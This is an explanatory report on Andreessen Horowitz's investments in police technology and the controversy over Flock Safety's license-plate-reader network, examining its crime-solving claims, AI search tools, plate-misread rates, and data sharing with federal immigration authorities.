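# Andreessen Horowitz's public-safety investments and the dispute over Flock Safety

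## What Andreessen Horowitz invested in and how Flock's system works

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an American venture capital firm founded by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, funds several companies that sell technology to police. The largest is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose cameras, known as automated license-plate readers (ALPRs), photograph passing cars and create a searchable record of each plate with the time and place. Police across the United States use the cameras to look for stolen cars, suspects and missing people, and agencies can search one another's records. Flock and its investors credit the system with solving crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. *Flock Safety has been a venture darling* (Gioino, 2026) reports allegations by privacy experts and civil liberties groups that officers have used the cameras to stalk people, including former partners, and that departments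 have shared data with federal immigration authorities in violation of state law.

### The firm and its public-safety portfolio

a16z invested in Flock through American Dynamism, its practice for companies that serve the US national interest. a16z lists the practice's fields as aerospace, defense, public safety, education, housing, supply chain, industrials and manufacturing, and describes its companies as ones that see the government as "a customer, competitor, or key stakeholder". The practice started around 2020 with a $600 million fund, according to Sourcery's *How Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, & David Ulevitch Started a16z’s American Dynamism*, an interview with Ulevitch, the general partner who led the practice with Katherine Boyle. Another $1.176 billion came from a later firm-wide raise of more than $15 billion, according to Particle.news' *Andreessen Horowitz Raises Over $15 Billion*.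 Together, the two sums match the fund total of "nearly $1.8B" given by the host of The Full Ratchet's podcast episode *American Dynamism*.

Ulevitch leads a16z's public-safety work. In *David Ulevitch*, the biography on its website, the firm credits him with leading its investments in Flock and the drone maker Skydio. His essays on policing describe some products that the firm has invested in.

In October 2023, *The Superhero Stack* (Ulevitch, 2023) gave the fullest account of what he was assembling, presenting five companies' products as parts of one system for police and other emergency services. Flock supplies fixed cameras that monitor vehicles. Prepared makes software that lets a 911 caller stream live video to the dispatcher. Skydio builds drones, and by Ulevitch's count some 1,200 US police departments were using drones such as Skydio's in some capacity. Aerodome offered "drones as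 a first responder", which fly to the scene of a call and film it before any officer arrives. Companies use Kodex to handle investigators' legal requests for customer data.

Ulevitch illustrated the combination with a car chase, in which the cameras identify the suspect's vehicle, software launches drones and directs officers, and the drones send video to the units on the ground. To show the gain in speed, he compared New York City's average emergency response time in 2022, nine and a half minutes, with a service like Aerodome, which can have a camera overhead within three minutes. The comparison deserves some caution because it sets a citywide average for real emergencies against a product's capability, and because a drone cannot make an arrest or treat an injury.

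The essay ends by expressing pride in "our public safety portfolio" but does not identify which of the five companies are in it. Ulevitch's biography lists Flock and Skydio among his investments. Aerodome was an independent company until Flock bought it in October 2024. Neither the essay nor the biography shows whether a16z owns shares in Prepared or Kodex. The firm's ties to police also extend beyond investment. Horowitz has made gifts to the Las Vegas department, which a16z said it was "proud to support" in *Safety First*.

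Flock has expanded beyond plate readers. When it published *An Important Update on Our Team* in December 2026, its website also offered drones, video cameras, gunshot detectors, mobile security trailers and a 911 product. A city can now buy most of what Ulevitch described through a single Flock contract, where it once would have needed several of his companies.

### Flock's founding and funding

Garrett Langley, an electrical engineer from Georgia Tech, started Flock in 2017 after a string of break-ins in his Atlanta neighborhood. He recruited two former colleagues, Matt Feury and Paige Todd, and the three had a first prototype within three weeks of starting work. Their earliest customers were homeowner associations. According to *Flock and the Future of Safety in American Cities*, a 2026 a16z newsletter, these suited a young company because their boards met every month, controlled their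 own dues and could approve a camera at $2,000 to $3,000 a year without a long procurement process. Flock also pitched each installation to local television stations, and the coverage brought in more neighborhoods. The company kept ownership of the cameras and leased them to customers, and it continued to do so as police became its main customers.

a16z led the company's Series D round in July 2021. Ulevitch and George (2021), in *Investing in Flock Safety*, gave two commercial reasons that help explain the later dispute. The first was price. Flock relied on software where older plate readers relied on expensive optics, so its devices cost roughly a tenth as much and a town could afford to cover many more streets. The other was what economists call a network effect: agencies could pool their records, so each new camera made the whole system more useful to everyone already on it. Homeowner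 associations still brought in over 40% of the business at that point, and police most of the rest. The two partners called Flock an "n of 1" company, effectively the only one in its market. That overstated things, since Motorola Solutions, Axon and several other firms also sell plate readers, but few of them courted neighborhoods as Flock did.

Tiger Global led a $150 million round in February 2022 that valued Flock at $3.5 billion, with a16z investing again. In March 2025 a16z led a $275 million round at a $7.5 billion valuation. A Flock spokeswoman told the Atlanta technology site Hypepotamus that the company was by then working with a16z's Growth team as well as American Dynamism (*Flock Safety — with fresh $275 million funding round — targets product innovation*).

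Published figures for Flock's 2026 valuation differ slightly. Flock told Gioino in August that it had raised $500 million at a valuation of $8.3 billion, and that annual recurring revenue had passed $500 million in the first half of the year. *Flock lays off over quarter of staff after nationwide backlash* (Gibbs, 2026) put the valuation at $8.4 billion as of April. At either valuation, investors paid between 16 and 17 times yearly revenue, which implies they expected considerable further growth. They agreed to that price before the company cut 28% of its staff in December.

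### One car through the system

A Flock camera photographs the back of every vehicle that passes, whether or not anyone is looking for it. The camera usually sits on a pole under a small solar panel. Flock states that it can photograph vehicles traveling at up to 100 miles per hour and from up to 75 feet away, in any light. Unlike a speed camera, it does not issue tickets.

Software then reads the plate and records other visible features, such as the make, model and color, a bumper sticker, a dent or a temporary paper tag. Together these form the vehicle signature, which Flock markets as a "vehicle fingerprint". Ulevitch and George regarded it as the main advance over older readers, which let an officer search only for a specific plate. Witnesses often miss the plate but remember an odd-colored bumper. The word "fingerprint" overstates the method's precision, though, because different cars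 can share a signature. A search for a dented silver sedan, for example, may return several cars for an investigator to sort through.

The camera sends the record over the cellular network to Flock's servers, where software checks the plate against lists of wanted or stolen vehicles, called hotlists. One hotlist comes from the FBI's National Crime Information Center, and state and local police add their own. If the plate matches an entry, nearby officers receive an alert at once, and an agency with Flock's drones can have one fly to the spot automatically. The sedan isn't on any list, so officers receive no alert.

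The servers still keep the record, with its time and location. The dispute begins with these stored records because they cover everyone who drove past, whereas a hotlist check takes a moment and singles out only vehicles that police already want. Each customer sets the retention period, the time before records are deleted, in its contract. Flock's default was 30 days until August 2026, when the company began to recommend seven. Gioino found that the Los Angeles Police Department's agreement guarantees five years.

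Suppose that five days later the victim of a burglary near the camera recalls a silver car with a damaged bumper. A detective can search for that description within a place and time range, look through the matching photographs and get a plate number from one of them. Searching for the plate then brings up the car's other recorded sightings, which, with enough cameras, begin to show where it goes and at what times of day. An audit log records who searched, when, for what and with what stated reason.

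Through Flock's national network, police agencies can search one another's camera records across the country, so a detective's query may return sightings from other counties and states. Ulevitch and George justified this sharing with the example of a kidnapped child driven across a state line, where a purely local system would lose track of the child. But the system does not limit searches to kidnappings, and an officer a thousand miles away can search a town's cameras for a reason its residents never considered when they paid for them. How far an agency can control such searches is one of the main points in dispute.

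### What the newer AI tools add

The system described so far can search only for a specific vehicle or one that matches a description. Three later products loosen that restriction.

FreeForm lets police search camera images by typing a plain-language description of anything that might appear in a scene. Flock has maintained that its plate readers "focus on vehicles, not people", but officers can also use FreeForm to search for people. Search records released through public records requests show police looking for individuals by clothing, height and tattoos, as well as by race, gender and perceived political affiliation.

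Nova links the plate scans to other personal records. Flock unveiled it in early 2025 as a platform for investigators to combine data from many sources, and some police agencies had early access by that May. A plate reader shows only that a certain car was at a certain location. To learn who was probably driving, an officer has to check other records, and Nova was meant to include public records and commercially available data in the same search. Flock also planned to include data that hackers had stolen and leaked, but it dropped that plan after the news site 404 Media reported on it.

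Flock's most far-reaching product is OS Investigate, formerly named Nightshift, an AI investigator that uses a set of tools to answer an officer's question. Wired reported on it in August 2026, after some of its code and prompts had leaked through publicly accessible Flock login pages. According to Wired, the tools could correlate plate scans with arrest records, dispatch logs, and commercial databases that hold Social Security numbers, birth dates, phone numbers and the names of relatives. One function, the "workup", runs what amounts to a background check on a named person from a single command.

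Most of the leaked prompts searched by behavior. One looked for anyone who had visited three or more retail locations within three days, and another for cars that had driven within a neighborhood during a given period. In the older kind of search, a detective starts with a suspect's plate and looks up where the car has been. OS Investigate also lets detectives search for cars that have behaved in a certain way and draw suspects from the results. The retail search would presumably help against organized shoplifting crews, but it would just as easily pick up someone visiting several stores to buy a sofa.

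Leaked code shows what a product can do, but not what any department has done with it. Flock told Wired that OS Investigate was still in development and being tested with a "small group of law enforcement partners". Langley compared it to a crime analyst who never sleeps.

### How large the network is

Published figures for Flock's reach vary, partly because they measure different things. In 2021 a16z counted states. *Drones, Data, and Deterrence* (2024), an a16z conversation between Ulevitch, Langley and Las Vegas sheriff McMahill, uses the number of cities instead. News reports since then have used the number of agencies or "communities".

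| Date | Reach | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Over 40 states | Ulevitch and George |
| January 2024 | Over 4,000 cities | Ulevitch and colleagues |
| March 2025 | 4,800 police agencies and nearly 1,000 businesses | Hypepotamus, from a press release |
| July 2026 | Over 6,000 communities in all 50 states | Flock |
| August 2026 | More than 5,000 communities in 49 states | Gioino |

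Flock has grown, but the table does not support a precise growth rate. Counts of agencies and communities are not interchangeable, because a city police department and the county sheriff are two agencies but may serve one community. The August 2026 figure is also lower than the one Flock gave a month earlier, and most of the figures come from the company or its investors. None of them counts cameras or the agencies that share their records with the national network. The number of those agencies would better indicate how far a single search reaches.

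In July 2026 Flock said it was scanning vehicles more than 20 billion times a month, or over 650 million times a day. If every customer kept scans for 30 days, the old default, Flock's servers would hold about 20 billion records at any time. If customers kept them for seven days, the total would be below five billion.

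## The case for the cameras, and whether they solve crimes

a16z's case for keeping records on this scale begins with the crimes that police never solve. More than half of US murders go unsolved, as do nearly 70% of robberies and 86% of car thefts, according to *Flock and the Future of Safety in American Cities*, the firm's newsletter of May 2026. A month earlier, Ulevitch and Immerman (2026), in *We Can (and Do) Solve Crime*, argued that police mostly lack information and that Flock can supply it.

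### The investors' argument

When Flock's founders asked police chiefs why they could not solve more crimes, the chiefs said they had too little evidence, especially license plates. The newsletter estimates that roughly 70% of US crimes involve a vehicle, so a plate or vehicle signature would often be a detective's quickest lead. Ulevitch and Immerman add that many departments are short of officers. They also think a few detectives solve far more cases than their colleagues because someone taught them better techniques, and they expect Flock to spread those techniques to everyone else.

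On this view, more evidence would also deter crime, because offenders respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the severity of the sentence. The newsletter cites a study of Denmark's DNA database, whose expansion made offenders easier to identify and reduced reoffending by 43% in the first year. If cameras have a similar effect, a city could have both less crime and fewer prisoners.

Ulevitch and Immerman also argue that the cameras make policing fairer. They contrast the "subjective policing of the past" with a "more objective policing of the future", in which a camera flags a stolen car and no officer has to judge who looks suspicious. According to the newsletter, Oakland adopted Flock specifically to stop officers from driving around looking for suspicious people. The investors compare the cameras to DNA testing, which has cleared hundreds of wrongly imprisoned Americans since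 1989.

They write that the backlash overlooks "vigilant protections" which ensure that Flock "cannot be used for surveillance or to violate privacy". In the newsletter's account, however, Langley accepts that people can misuse Flock and argues that the search logs will expose them. The newsletter cites a Richmond, Virginia, police sergeant who broke state law by sharing a vehicle image with an FBI agent and was caught by a routine audit. Such audits are a real safeguard, but they detect misuse only after it happens, so the April claim that the protections rule out violations is too strong.

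Austin, Texas, gave a16z its best single case. In the spring of 2026 three teenagers stole a handgun from a gun shop there and, over the next 28 hours, shot four people and stole five vehicles. Austin police asked nearby agencies to look for a white Kia. Police in Manor, 12 miles east, found it 38 minutes later because a Flock camera had matched its plate. Officers caught two suspects within the hour and the third after a long search. Austin had ended its own Flock contract in June 2025 over privacy concerns, and when reporters asked police chief Lisa Davis whether plate readers could have helped, she said yes. An earlier alert on one of the stolen cars might well have prevented some of the shootings. However, the Manor match was a hotlist match, which doesn't require police to keep weeks of records on everyone else.

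Ulevitch and Immerman's own figures cast doubt on the idea that police solve too few crimes because they lack information. They report that police solved over 90% of murders in 1961 and under 50% in 2021, yet DNA and other technology gave investigators far more evidence over the same period. They suggest that the justice system now requires stronger proof, and staffing has also fallen. Both could explain the decline, but extra evidence may not help much in a department with nobody free to follow it up.

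### Horowitz's gifts to the Las Vegas police

a16z often cites Las Vegas as proof that the technology works. Ben Horowitz and his wife Felicia paid for much of that technology themselves, and in October 2024 a16z published his list of their gifts to the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department. The Nevada Independent's *Vegas police are big users of license plate readers* found two more, from October 2025, in the minutes of a police finance committee.

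| Gift | Amount | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| Computer terminals for officers | $800,000 | a16z |
| Gym, ice machine and cappuccino machine for 911 staff | About $120,000 | a16z |
| Emergency-call technology from Prepared | $400,000 | a16z |
| Flock and Skydio products | About $6.3 million | a16z |
| Flock plate readers (2025) | Almost $1.9 million | The Nevada Independent |
| Supporting software for the readers (2025) | $2.47 million | The Nevada Independent |

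The gifts up to October 2024 came to about $7.6 million, and close to 90% of that went toward products from companies a16z had invested in. Horowitz identified Prepared as one of those companies. The 2025 gifts brought the total to about $12 million and included a subscription to Nova, Flock's tool for combining plate scans with personal data.

Horowitz's first reason was that Felicia had lost many friends to murder in the dangerous neighborhood where she grew up. He argued that better intelligence makes police, suspects and bystanders safer by preventing armed confrontations and car chases. He also thought that public agencies have trouble budgeting for new technology and that a gift would help the department get started. He chose Las Vegas because he considered its police perhaps the best in the country, citing their 92% murder solve rate.

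The money goes through a private police foundation, so Nevada's open-meeting law does not cover discussions of how police use the cameras. The Clark County Commission did not discuss the cameras at any meeting in 2025, though the department runs about 200 of them on city or county infrastructure. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told The Nevada Independent that this was "a short circuit of the democratic process". He pointed out that residents of other cities often get to debate Flock at council meetings.

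Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told the same outlet that the donors had a financial interest in showing that Flock works in Las Vegas, since they could then sell it elsewhere. A former Las Vegas officer worried about who would pay once the department relied on the cameras and the gifts stopped. According to DroneXL's summary of a TechCrunch investigation, the department's chief of staff forwarded a Skydio proposal to Horowitz and answered his question about deployment with "Whatever you want, Ben". But Horowitz also asked in that exchange why the plan covered more places than he had expected, which suggests that he wasn't only after a bigger order.

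Ferguson is right that the interest exists, but direct sales can't be the main part of it. Even if Flock had received all $6.3 million, that would be a small fraction of the more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue it reported in August 2026. The publicity is probably worth more. Both of a16z's 2026 essays cite the city's results, and the newsletter calls the arrangement a "public-private partnership" without mentioning that Horowitz's family foundation bought most of the cameras.

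The drop in crime is hard to credit to the gifts. Horowitz reported that homicides fell from 101 in 2023 to 80 in 2024, shootings from 668 to 525, and property crimes by 11%. He published these figures in October, so the 2024 figures cannot cover the full year. Crime was also falling in much of the country after the pandemic, and Ingraham (2026), in *How Flock is trying to take credit for the post-pandemic crime drop*, accuses the company of taking credit for that decline. Horowitz offered no comparison with a similar city that lacked the technology, and without one, nobody can tell how many of the 21 fewer homicides the cameras and drones account for.

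The murder solve rate is even weaker evidence. The newsletter presents a rate of "well over 90%" as one of the results of the Flock partnership, but Horowitz had already given the 92% rate as a reason for choosing Las Vegas. The rate was 94% by October 2024, an increase of two percentage points, which on 80 homicides is fewer than two cases.

Horowitz also gave figures for Flock alone, which show stolen-vehicle alerts rising from 2,841 to 4,194 and arrests from 544 to 639. The cameras helped police make more arrests, but with diminishing returns. The 1,353 additional alerts brought only 95 additional arrests, and the arrest rate fell from about 19 per 100 alerts to 15. Perhaps the extra cameras kept flagging the same cars, or officers could not reach them in time.

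His most convincing figure is about 911 calls, not cameras. The share of calls that operators answered within 15 seconds rose from 66% to 95% after gifts meant specifically to speed up answering.

### How many crimes Flock solves

Flock's national totals are inconsistent. In early 2024 Langley said that Flock solved about 2,200 crimes a day, or about 803,000 a year, according to Forbes' *Flock Installed AI Cameras In This Small City* (2024). Ulevitch and Immerman gave 700,000 a year in April 2026, although Flock had by then expanded from about 4,000 cities to some 6,000 communities. The May newsletter first said that Flock "supported" over a million criminal cases in 2025, then in its closing paragraphs said that Flock had "helped solve" over a million. The figure for missing people also changed, from over 1,000 cases in April to over 10,000 people a year in May.

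According to the newsletter, Flock sometimes supplies the first lead and sometimes nearly all the evidence. The totals for cases "supported" or "solved" don't separate the two, and none comes with an estimate of how many cases police would have solved anyway. In a notice under the April essay, a16z says it has not independently verified information from its portfolio companies.

A February 2024 paper by two Flock employees and two academics concluded that police solve 10% of reported US crime using Flock. Flock Safety surveyed its customers between April and June 2023, combined their answers with FBI crime data, and used regression, a statistical method, to separate the effect of the cameras from other factors. The analysis covered 246 customers. Forbes showed the paper to six criminal justice academics, who all found problems with it. Jeffrey Fagan of Columbia University doubted that it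 would survive peer review. Sarah Brayne of the University of Texas compared it to predicting an election by polling one's friends, because Flock's customers are not a random sample of police agencies.

Johnny Nhan, one of the two academics on the paper, also told 404 Media, for *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*, that he would have done things "much differently". He said police departments' records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis. The problem with the records is more damaging than the sampling problem, because a better sample of the same records would not fix it.

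The May newsletter doubled the figure, claiming that Flock helps solve roughly 20% of all reported crime where it operates. That would be remarkable because, by the newsletter's own figures, police nationally solve only 14% of car thefts, the crime plate readers are best suited to solving.

### Before-and-after claims about cities

Forbes also checked Flock's claims about four cities. In San Marino, California, residential burglaries fell from 32 in the first five months of 2020 to seven in the same months of 2021, after the cameras arrived, and Flock advertised a 70% drop in all crime. But burglaries in the town rose from 60 in 2019 to 63 in 2023, and serious crimes from 230 to 231. Its police chief said he needed to talk to Flock's marketing staff. For a neighborhood in Dayton, Ohio, Flock claimed a 43% drop measured from 2018, two years before its cameras went up; the drop from 2019 to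 2020 was 28%. In Fort Worth, Texas, Flock cited a 22% decline in violent crime in one neighborhood, while a broad measure of crime across the city rose 5% between 2021 and 2023. In Lexington, Kentucky, crime had fallen only slightly, and a police lieutenant expected faster investigations but no demonstrable effect on crime.

Flock replied that its case studies were meant to show how different communities use the technology to solve cases. Forbes's comparisons discredit the advertising, but they cannot show that the cameras failed, because burglaries might have risen further without them. The San Marino chief himself said the cameras had helped his officers find suspects and rule out false leads.

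a16z's more recent examples have similar weaknesses. Its newsletter reports that major crimes in San Francisco fell 44% from 2023 to 2025, after the city deployed 400 plate readers and 80 drones in 2024. Yet property crime was already down 33% on the previous year when the City of San Francisco announced that the first 100 readers were in place. GrowSF's *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026), an analysis by a local advocacy group, dates the sharp fall in break-ins to September 2023, when the city began an enforcement drive against organized crews. From 2022 to 2025, thefts from vehicles fell 78% in San Francisco and 37% statewide, so something local did make a difference. The timing points to the enforcement drive first, with the cameras perhaps helping to sustain the gains.

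a16z argues that removing the cameras harmed Denver. Homicides there fell from 96 in 2021 to 37 in 2025, while police concentrated officers, better lighting and plate readers on the most violent blocks. The city switched off its 110 readers on March 31, 2026, and three weeks later the police chief said homicides were running 50% above the previous year. At the 2025 pace, Denver would have had about 11 by then, so the increase amounts to five or six deaths, and the cameras were on for most of that period. The chief said losing them had hampered investigations, but he did not blame their loss for the killings.

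Critics can also choose cities that support their case. In Atlanta, where Flock is based, police have been solving a smaller share of crimes despite a network of 5,000 cameras, according to Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes*, though that comparison also has no control group.

### What controlled studies found

Better evidence comes from studies that compare places or cases with and without cameras. The earliest of these studies tested license plate readers mounted on patrol cars. Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University sent camera-equipped patrols to auto-theft hot spots in two jurisdictions. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places* rates their trial as very rigorous and reports no evidence of an effect. A second trial, in Arizona, led to more arrests and more recovered cars but did not reduce thefts.

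*The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) examined a fixed network of nearly 100 readers in Charlotte, North Carolina. Police solved more auto thefts and robberies after the network was installed, especially where the readers were concentrated. Once the researchers controlled for other differences between cases, the improvement was no longer statistically significant, so chance could explain it. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* points out that Charlotte was also running a real-time crime center and many ordinary surveillance cameras. A 2025 evaluation in Atlantic City, New Jersey, found declines in shootings, car thefts and property crime, but the city had started another anti-crime program in the same month as its cameras.

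The largest study so far is a 2026 working paper by the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both former police officers. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) states that the company supplied the installation data but did not fund the research or shape its results. Mourtgos and Adams studied 216 agencies that switched on their first cameras between 2017 and 2023. They compared each agency's crime figures before and after the month it did so with those of agencies without cameras. Their article for City Journal puts the comparison group at 1,800 agencies, while other accounts put it at 3,108.

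This method works only if both groups would have followed similar trends without the cameras. West (2026) examined that condition in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft* for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that has sued over Flock cameras in Norfolk, Virginia.

| Outcome over the first year | Estimated change | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Car thefts | Down 11% | Thefts were already falling, relative to other agencies, in the four months before |
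| Car thefts relative to other property crime | Down 5.2% | The two groups had similar trends beforehand |
| Arrest rate for car theft | Up 15.9% | The rise began three months before the cameras |
| Recovery time, among recovered cars | 0.28 days shorter | No overall improvement across all stolen cars |

As Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge, departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft. Such a push could explain both early trends. Flock's summary leads with the 11% and mentions the early rise in arrests but leaves out the early fall in thefts. The 5.2% figure is more credible because the trends matched beforehand, and West accepts that it could count as evidence of an effect. A fall of about 5% in car thefts would be worthwhile for many cities, but it is far short of Langley's prediction, quoted in Techdirt's *Flock Safety Claims It Can Rid The US Of Crime*, that Flock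 would eradicate almost all US crime within ten years.

The study also suggests a limit to a16z's deterrence argument. West, like a16z, accepts that a higher risk of arrest discourages crime. But police nationally made arrests in only 8.2% of reported car thefts in 2023. Even if the cameras caused the whole 15.9% increase, that would raise the rate to only about 9.5%. Ulevitch and Immerman want offenders to know that they will get caught, but at that rate about nine in ten reported car thefts would still not lead to an arrest.

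Cameras may also push some thefts elsewhere. The newsletter itself reports that Oakland's crime went up when San Francisco adopted Flock, because criminals crossed the city line. a16z treats this as a reason for Oakland to buy cameras too, but it also means one city's decline can overstate the benefit to the region. Mourtgos and Adams did not examine violent crime, so their study can't support a16z's claims about murder in Las Vegas or Denver.

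### Misread plates and wrongful stops

The claim that cameras make policing more objective depends on how accurately they read plates. The surveillance research firm IPVM found a 10% error rate when it tested a Flock camera in 2021, a result Flock disputed. Police in Roseville, California, later reviewed 1,427 Flock alerts from 2023 and 2024 for cars that were stolen or linked to felonies, and found that 71% came from misread plates, Business Insider reported in 2026. Flock called the deployment "particularly unique", saying that Roseville used older hardware, mounted its cameras higher than recommended and photographed only the rear of cars. However, Flock's standard plate readers also photograph the rear, so that part of the setup was not unusual.

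The Roseville figure of 71% is a share of alerts, not of all the plates the cameras read. Because wanted cars are so rare, even a small error rate can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose that 100,000 cars pass a camera and ten of them are stolen. If the software wrongly matches one car in 4,000 to a hotlist, officers will receive 25 false alerts and at most ten true ones, so at least 71% of their alerts will be wrong. Officers who treat an alert as proof will therefore often stop innocent drivers, so it matters whether they check the plate themselves first.

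In Sherwood, Arkansas, police ordered a couple out of their car at gunpoint after a Flock camera misread one digit of their plate. The Institute for Justice has documented at least 31 cases in which errors involving plate readers led police to stop innocent drivers, according to Reason Foundation. Camera misreads caused about a third of these cases. Most of the others came from human mistakes, such as officers entering the wrong information or misinterpreting the system's results.

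Police can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct reading. In September 2025, a Flock camera in Bow Mar, Colorado, recorded a truck matching Chrisanna Elser's around the time someone stole a package nearby. An officer issued her a summons on that basis alone and declined to look at dashcam and doorbell footage she said would clear her. The department dropped the case after she spent two weeks gathering evidence of her innocence.

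## The case against, and the record of data sharing and misuse

More accurate cameras would have spared some of these drivers, but civil liberties groups object mainly to Flock recording everyone's movements. They would oppose this even if the system read every plate correctly and no officer abused it.

### The argument against recording everyone

In March 2022, when Flock had cameras in 1,400 cities and photographed more than a billion vehicles a month, the ACLU published *Fast-Growing Company Flock is Building a New AI-Driven Mass-Surveillance System* (Stanley, 2022). Its policy analyst Jay Stanley wrote that a neighborhood association buying a Flock camera was also adding it to a nationwide police network. With enough cameras, police could reconstruct almost any driver's movements for as far back as the records went. Even 30 days of trips can reveal someone's politics, religion, medical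 care or love life. Stanley thought that officials with such records would be tempted to abuse them, and that people who knew about the records would be less willing to protest.

He accepted that drivers have to display their plates, and that readers would pose few risks if they only checked plates against sound hotlists. In February 2023, the ACLU's *How to Pump the Brakes on Your Police Department's Use of Flock* went further, stating that the group does not generally object to using readers to find stolen cars, respond to alerts about abducted children or collect tolls, as long as police place the cameras fairly and keep the lists accurate. The ACLU opposes the government tracking people without "individualized suspicion", meaning a reason to suspect that particular person of wrongdoing.

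The ACLU's model is a New Hampshire law that requires police to delete a scan within three minutes unless it matches a hotlist. The Manor police could still have found the white Kia under that rule. But a detective who learned five days after a burglary that the suspect drove a dented silver sedan would find nothing to search. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about the stored history, which is useful to investigators and worrying to the ACLU because nobody knows in advance whose movements will matter.

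By 2026 the ACLU was running a campaign called "Get the Flock Out". Its leader, Chad Marlow, told a US Senate subcommittee in September that Flock's 20 billion scans a month came to about 57 for every person in the country. In *Statement of Chad A. Marlow*, Marlow (2026) blamed the growth of plate readers on venture capital and AI. He argued that investors wanted windfall profits, which the industry could deliver only by adding cameras, keeping data longer and sharing more of it.

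a16z's partners made much the same point about scale when they praised Flock's network effect in 2021. But Marlow's claim about retention fits less well, since Flock had cut its recommended period from 30 days to seven the month before he testified. He also said that the investment did not reflect an interest in public safety, which is a claim about motives that he could not really demonstrate.

Marlow's point about AI is stronger. Drivers once had some protection because no police department had the staff to go through billions of scans. Software can now pick out the cars that regularly visit a clinic, a church or a political meeting. Marlow gave the hypothetical example of a man who stays away from Alcoholics Anonymous because a camera near the church would record his car every Tuesday evening. This kind of harm is hard to measure because nobody records the meetings people skip. Retaliation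 is easier to document, and the ACLU of Northern California says police in Kansas used Flock to pursue a man who had written an op-ed criticizing their department.

### Critics on the left and right

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that plate readers create more problems than they solve and has called Flock's Nova platform a "dystopian panopticon". The EFF also defended Will Freeman, who runs DeFlock, a public map of camera locations, after Flock threatened him with legal action in January 2025.

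The Institute for Justice, on the libertarian right, wants police to get a warrant before they search a plate database, whichever company sells the cameras. Michael Soyfer, one of its attorneys, says the basic problem is that the systems put private information about people's movements "in the hands of every officer". The ACLU also supports warrants, but it would prefer that police delete nearly every scan within minutes, which would leave them little to search.

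Republican politicians have also criticized the camera companies. *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators* (Robles, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who chaired the hearing at which Marlow testified, faulted the companies for leaving their customers to police themselves. In West Virginia, Republican lawmakers have led the questioning of Flock. But conservatives disagree about the readers. Reason Foundation notes that Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has defended them in The Atlantic while acknowledging that they intrude on privacy.

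In December 2025 Langley emailed Flock's police customers to say that they and the company were "under coordinated attack" from activists who wanted to defund the police and "normalize lawlessness". *Flock CEO Goes Ballistic on Critics* (Stanley, 2026) quotes a reply from Jim Williams, the police chief of Staunton, Virginia, who did not think he was under attack. Williams wrote that local residents were asking him whether police could misuse the data, and he called this "democracy in action".

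### How local records reach other agencies

Councilors in Syracuse, New York, found that police around the country had searched the city's records 4.4 million times, Stanley wrote in August 2025. A council member in Gig Harbor, Washington, pointed out that a nearby city belonged to 593 sharing networks and asked what would stop it from passing on Gig Harbor's data. At least eight Arizona agencies had run more than 110,000 searches over four years without buying cameras or holding a paid contract, the Arizona Center for Investigative Reporting found in November 2026.

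Local officers can also search on behalf of federal agents, so those agents don't need their own Flock accounts. In May 2025 it emerged that police were running national searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Illinois law bans sharing the data with ICE, but the city of Evanston learned of at least seven ICE searches of its records and cut off out-of-state access. California has prohibited police from giving plate data to federal and out-of-state agencies since 2016, but reporters found in 2025 that several departments were doing so.

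In 2019 the ACLU of Northern California described how ICE got plate data through friendly local officers with access to Motorola's database, so the problem did not begin with Flock. State bans are also difficult to enforce across a national network, because a state can discipline its own police but has little power over an officer in another state who shares search results.

Langley had known for years that this could happen. Stanley's 2022 paper quotes him telling Vice News that, if immigration searches were legal in a state, Flock "would not be in a position to stop them". Flock later said in a blog post that ICE had no direct access to its network. The ACLU called that statement misleading in July 2026 because the company knew about the indirect route. Langley then acknowledged on a podcast that ICE did have indirect access, but said that Flock "can't make that our problem as a company".

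In 2025 Flock also worked directly with federal agencies, running a pilot program with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE. Its stated purpose was to fight human trafficking and fentanyl distribution. Some local governments had approved the agencies' requests without looking closely, and others had not realized they had signed up for national sharing. Langley also falsely said that Flock had no federal contracts. The company halted the pilot that August, citing "confusion and concerns" about the purpose of the investigations.

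Halting it did not end federal access. Flock customers can also give a single named agency access to their cameras without opening them to the whole network, which Flock calls one-to-one sharing. In August 2026, Flock told West Virginia lawmakers that federal agencies could not access local camera data. In November its chief legal officer, Dan Haley, testified that federal agencies were Flock customers and could receive a city's data through one-to-one sharing, the Charleston Gazette-Mail reported. The August witness may have been thinking only of the national network, but lawmakers who wanted to know whether federal agents could see their constituents' movements were given the wrong answer.

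One-to-one sharing at least requires a local decision, but a city that approves an agency cannot easily control what the agency searches for. Police in Richmond, Virginia, agreed to share plate data with the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, and discovered in June 2025 that the bureau had been making immigration-related searches without telling them. Richmond then ended the arrangement.

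### The search for a woman in Texas

In Johnson County, Texas, a sheriff's officer used Flock to look for a woman who had had an abortion. The search covered about 83,000 cameras nationwide, a figure that indicates the network's reach better than Flock's counts of cities or communities. Some of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal and the law explicitly prohibits collecting data for such an investigation.

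Sheriff Adam King denied that the investigation was about an abortion. Flock described it on its website as a search for a missing person, and the authorities said they had been worried about the woman's safety.

A detective's sworn affidavit contradicts that account. According to the affidavit, deputies opened a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus" after a report from a man said to be the woman's partner. They logged evidence that she had managed the abortion herself and consulted prosecutors about possibly charging her. The case stayed open for weeks, and detectives interviewed the woman and read her text messages about the abortion. 404 Media reported that the authorities gave the safety explanation only after they learned of allegations that the partner had abused her.

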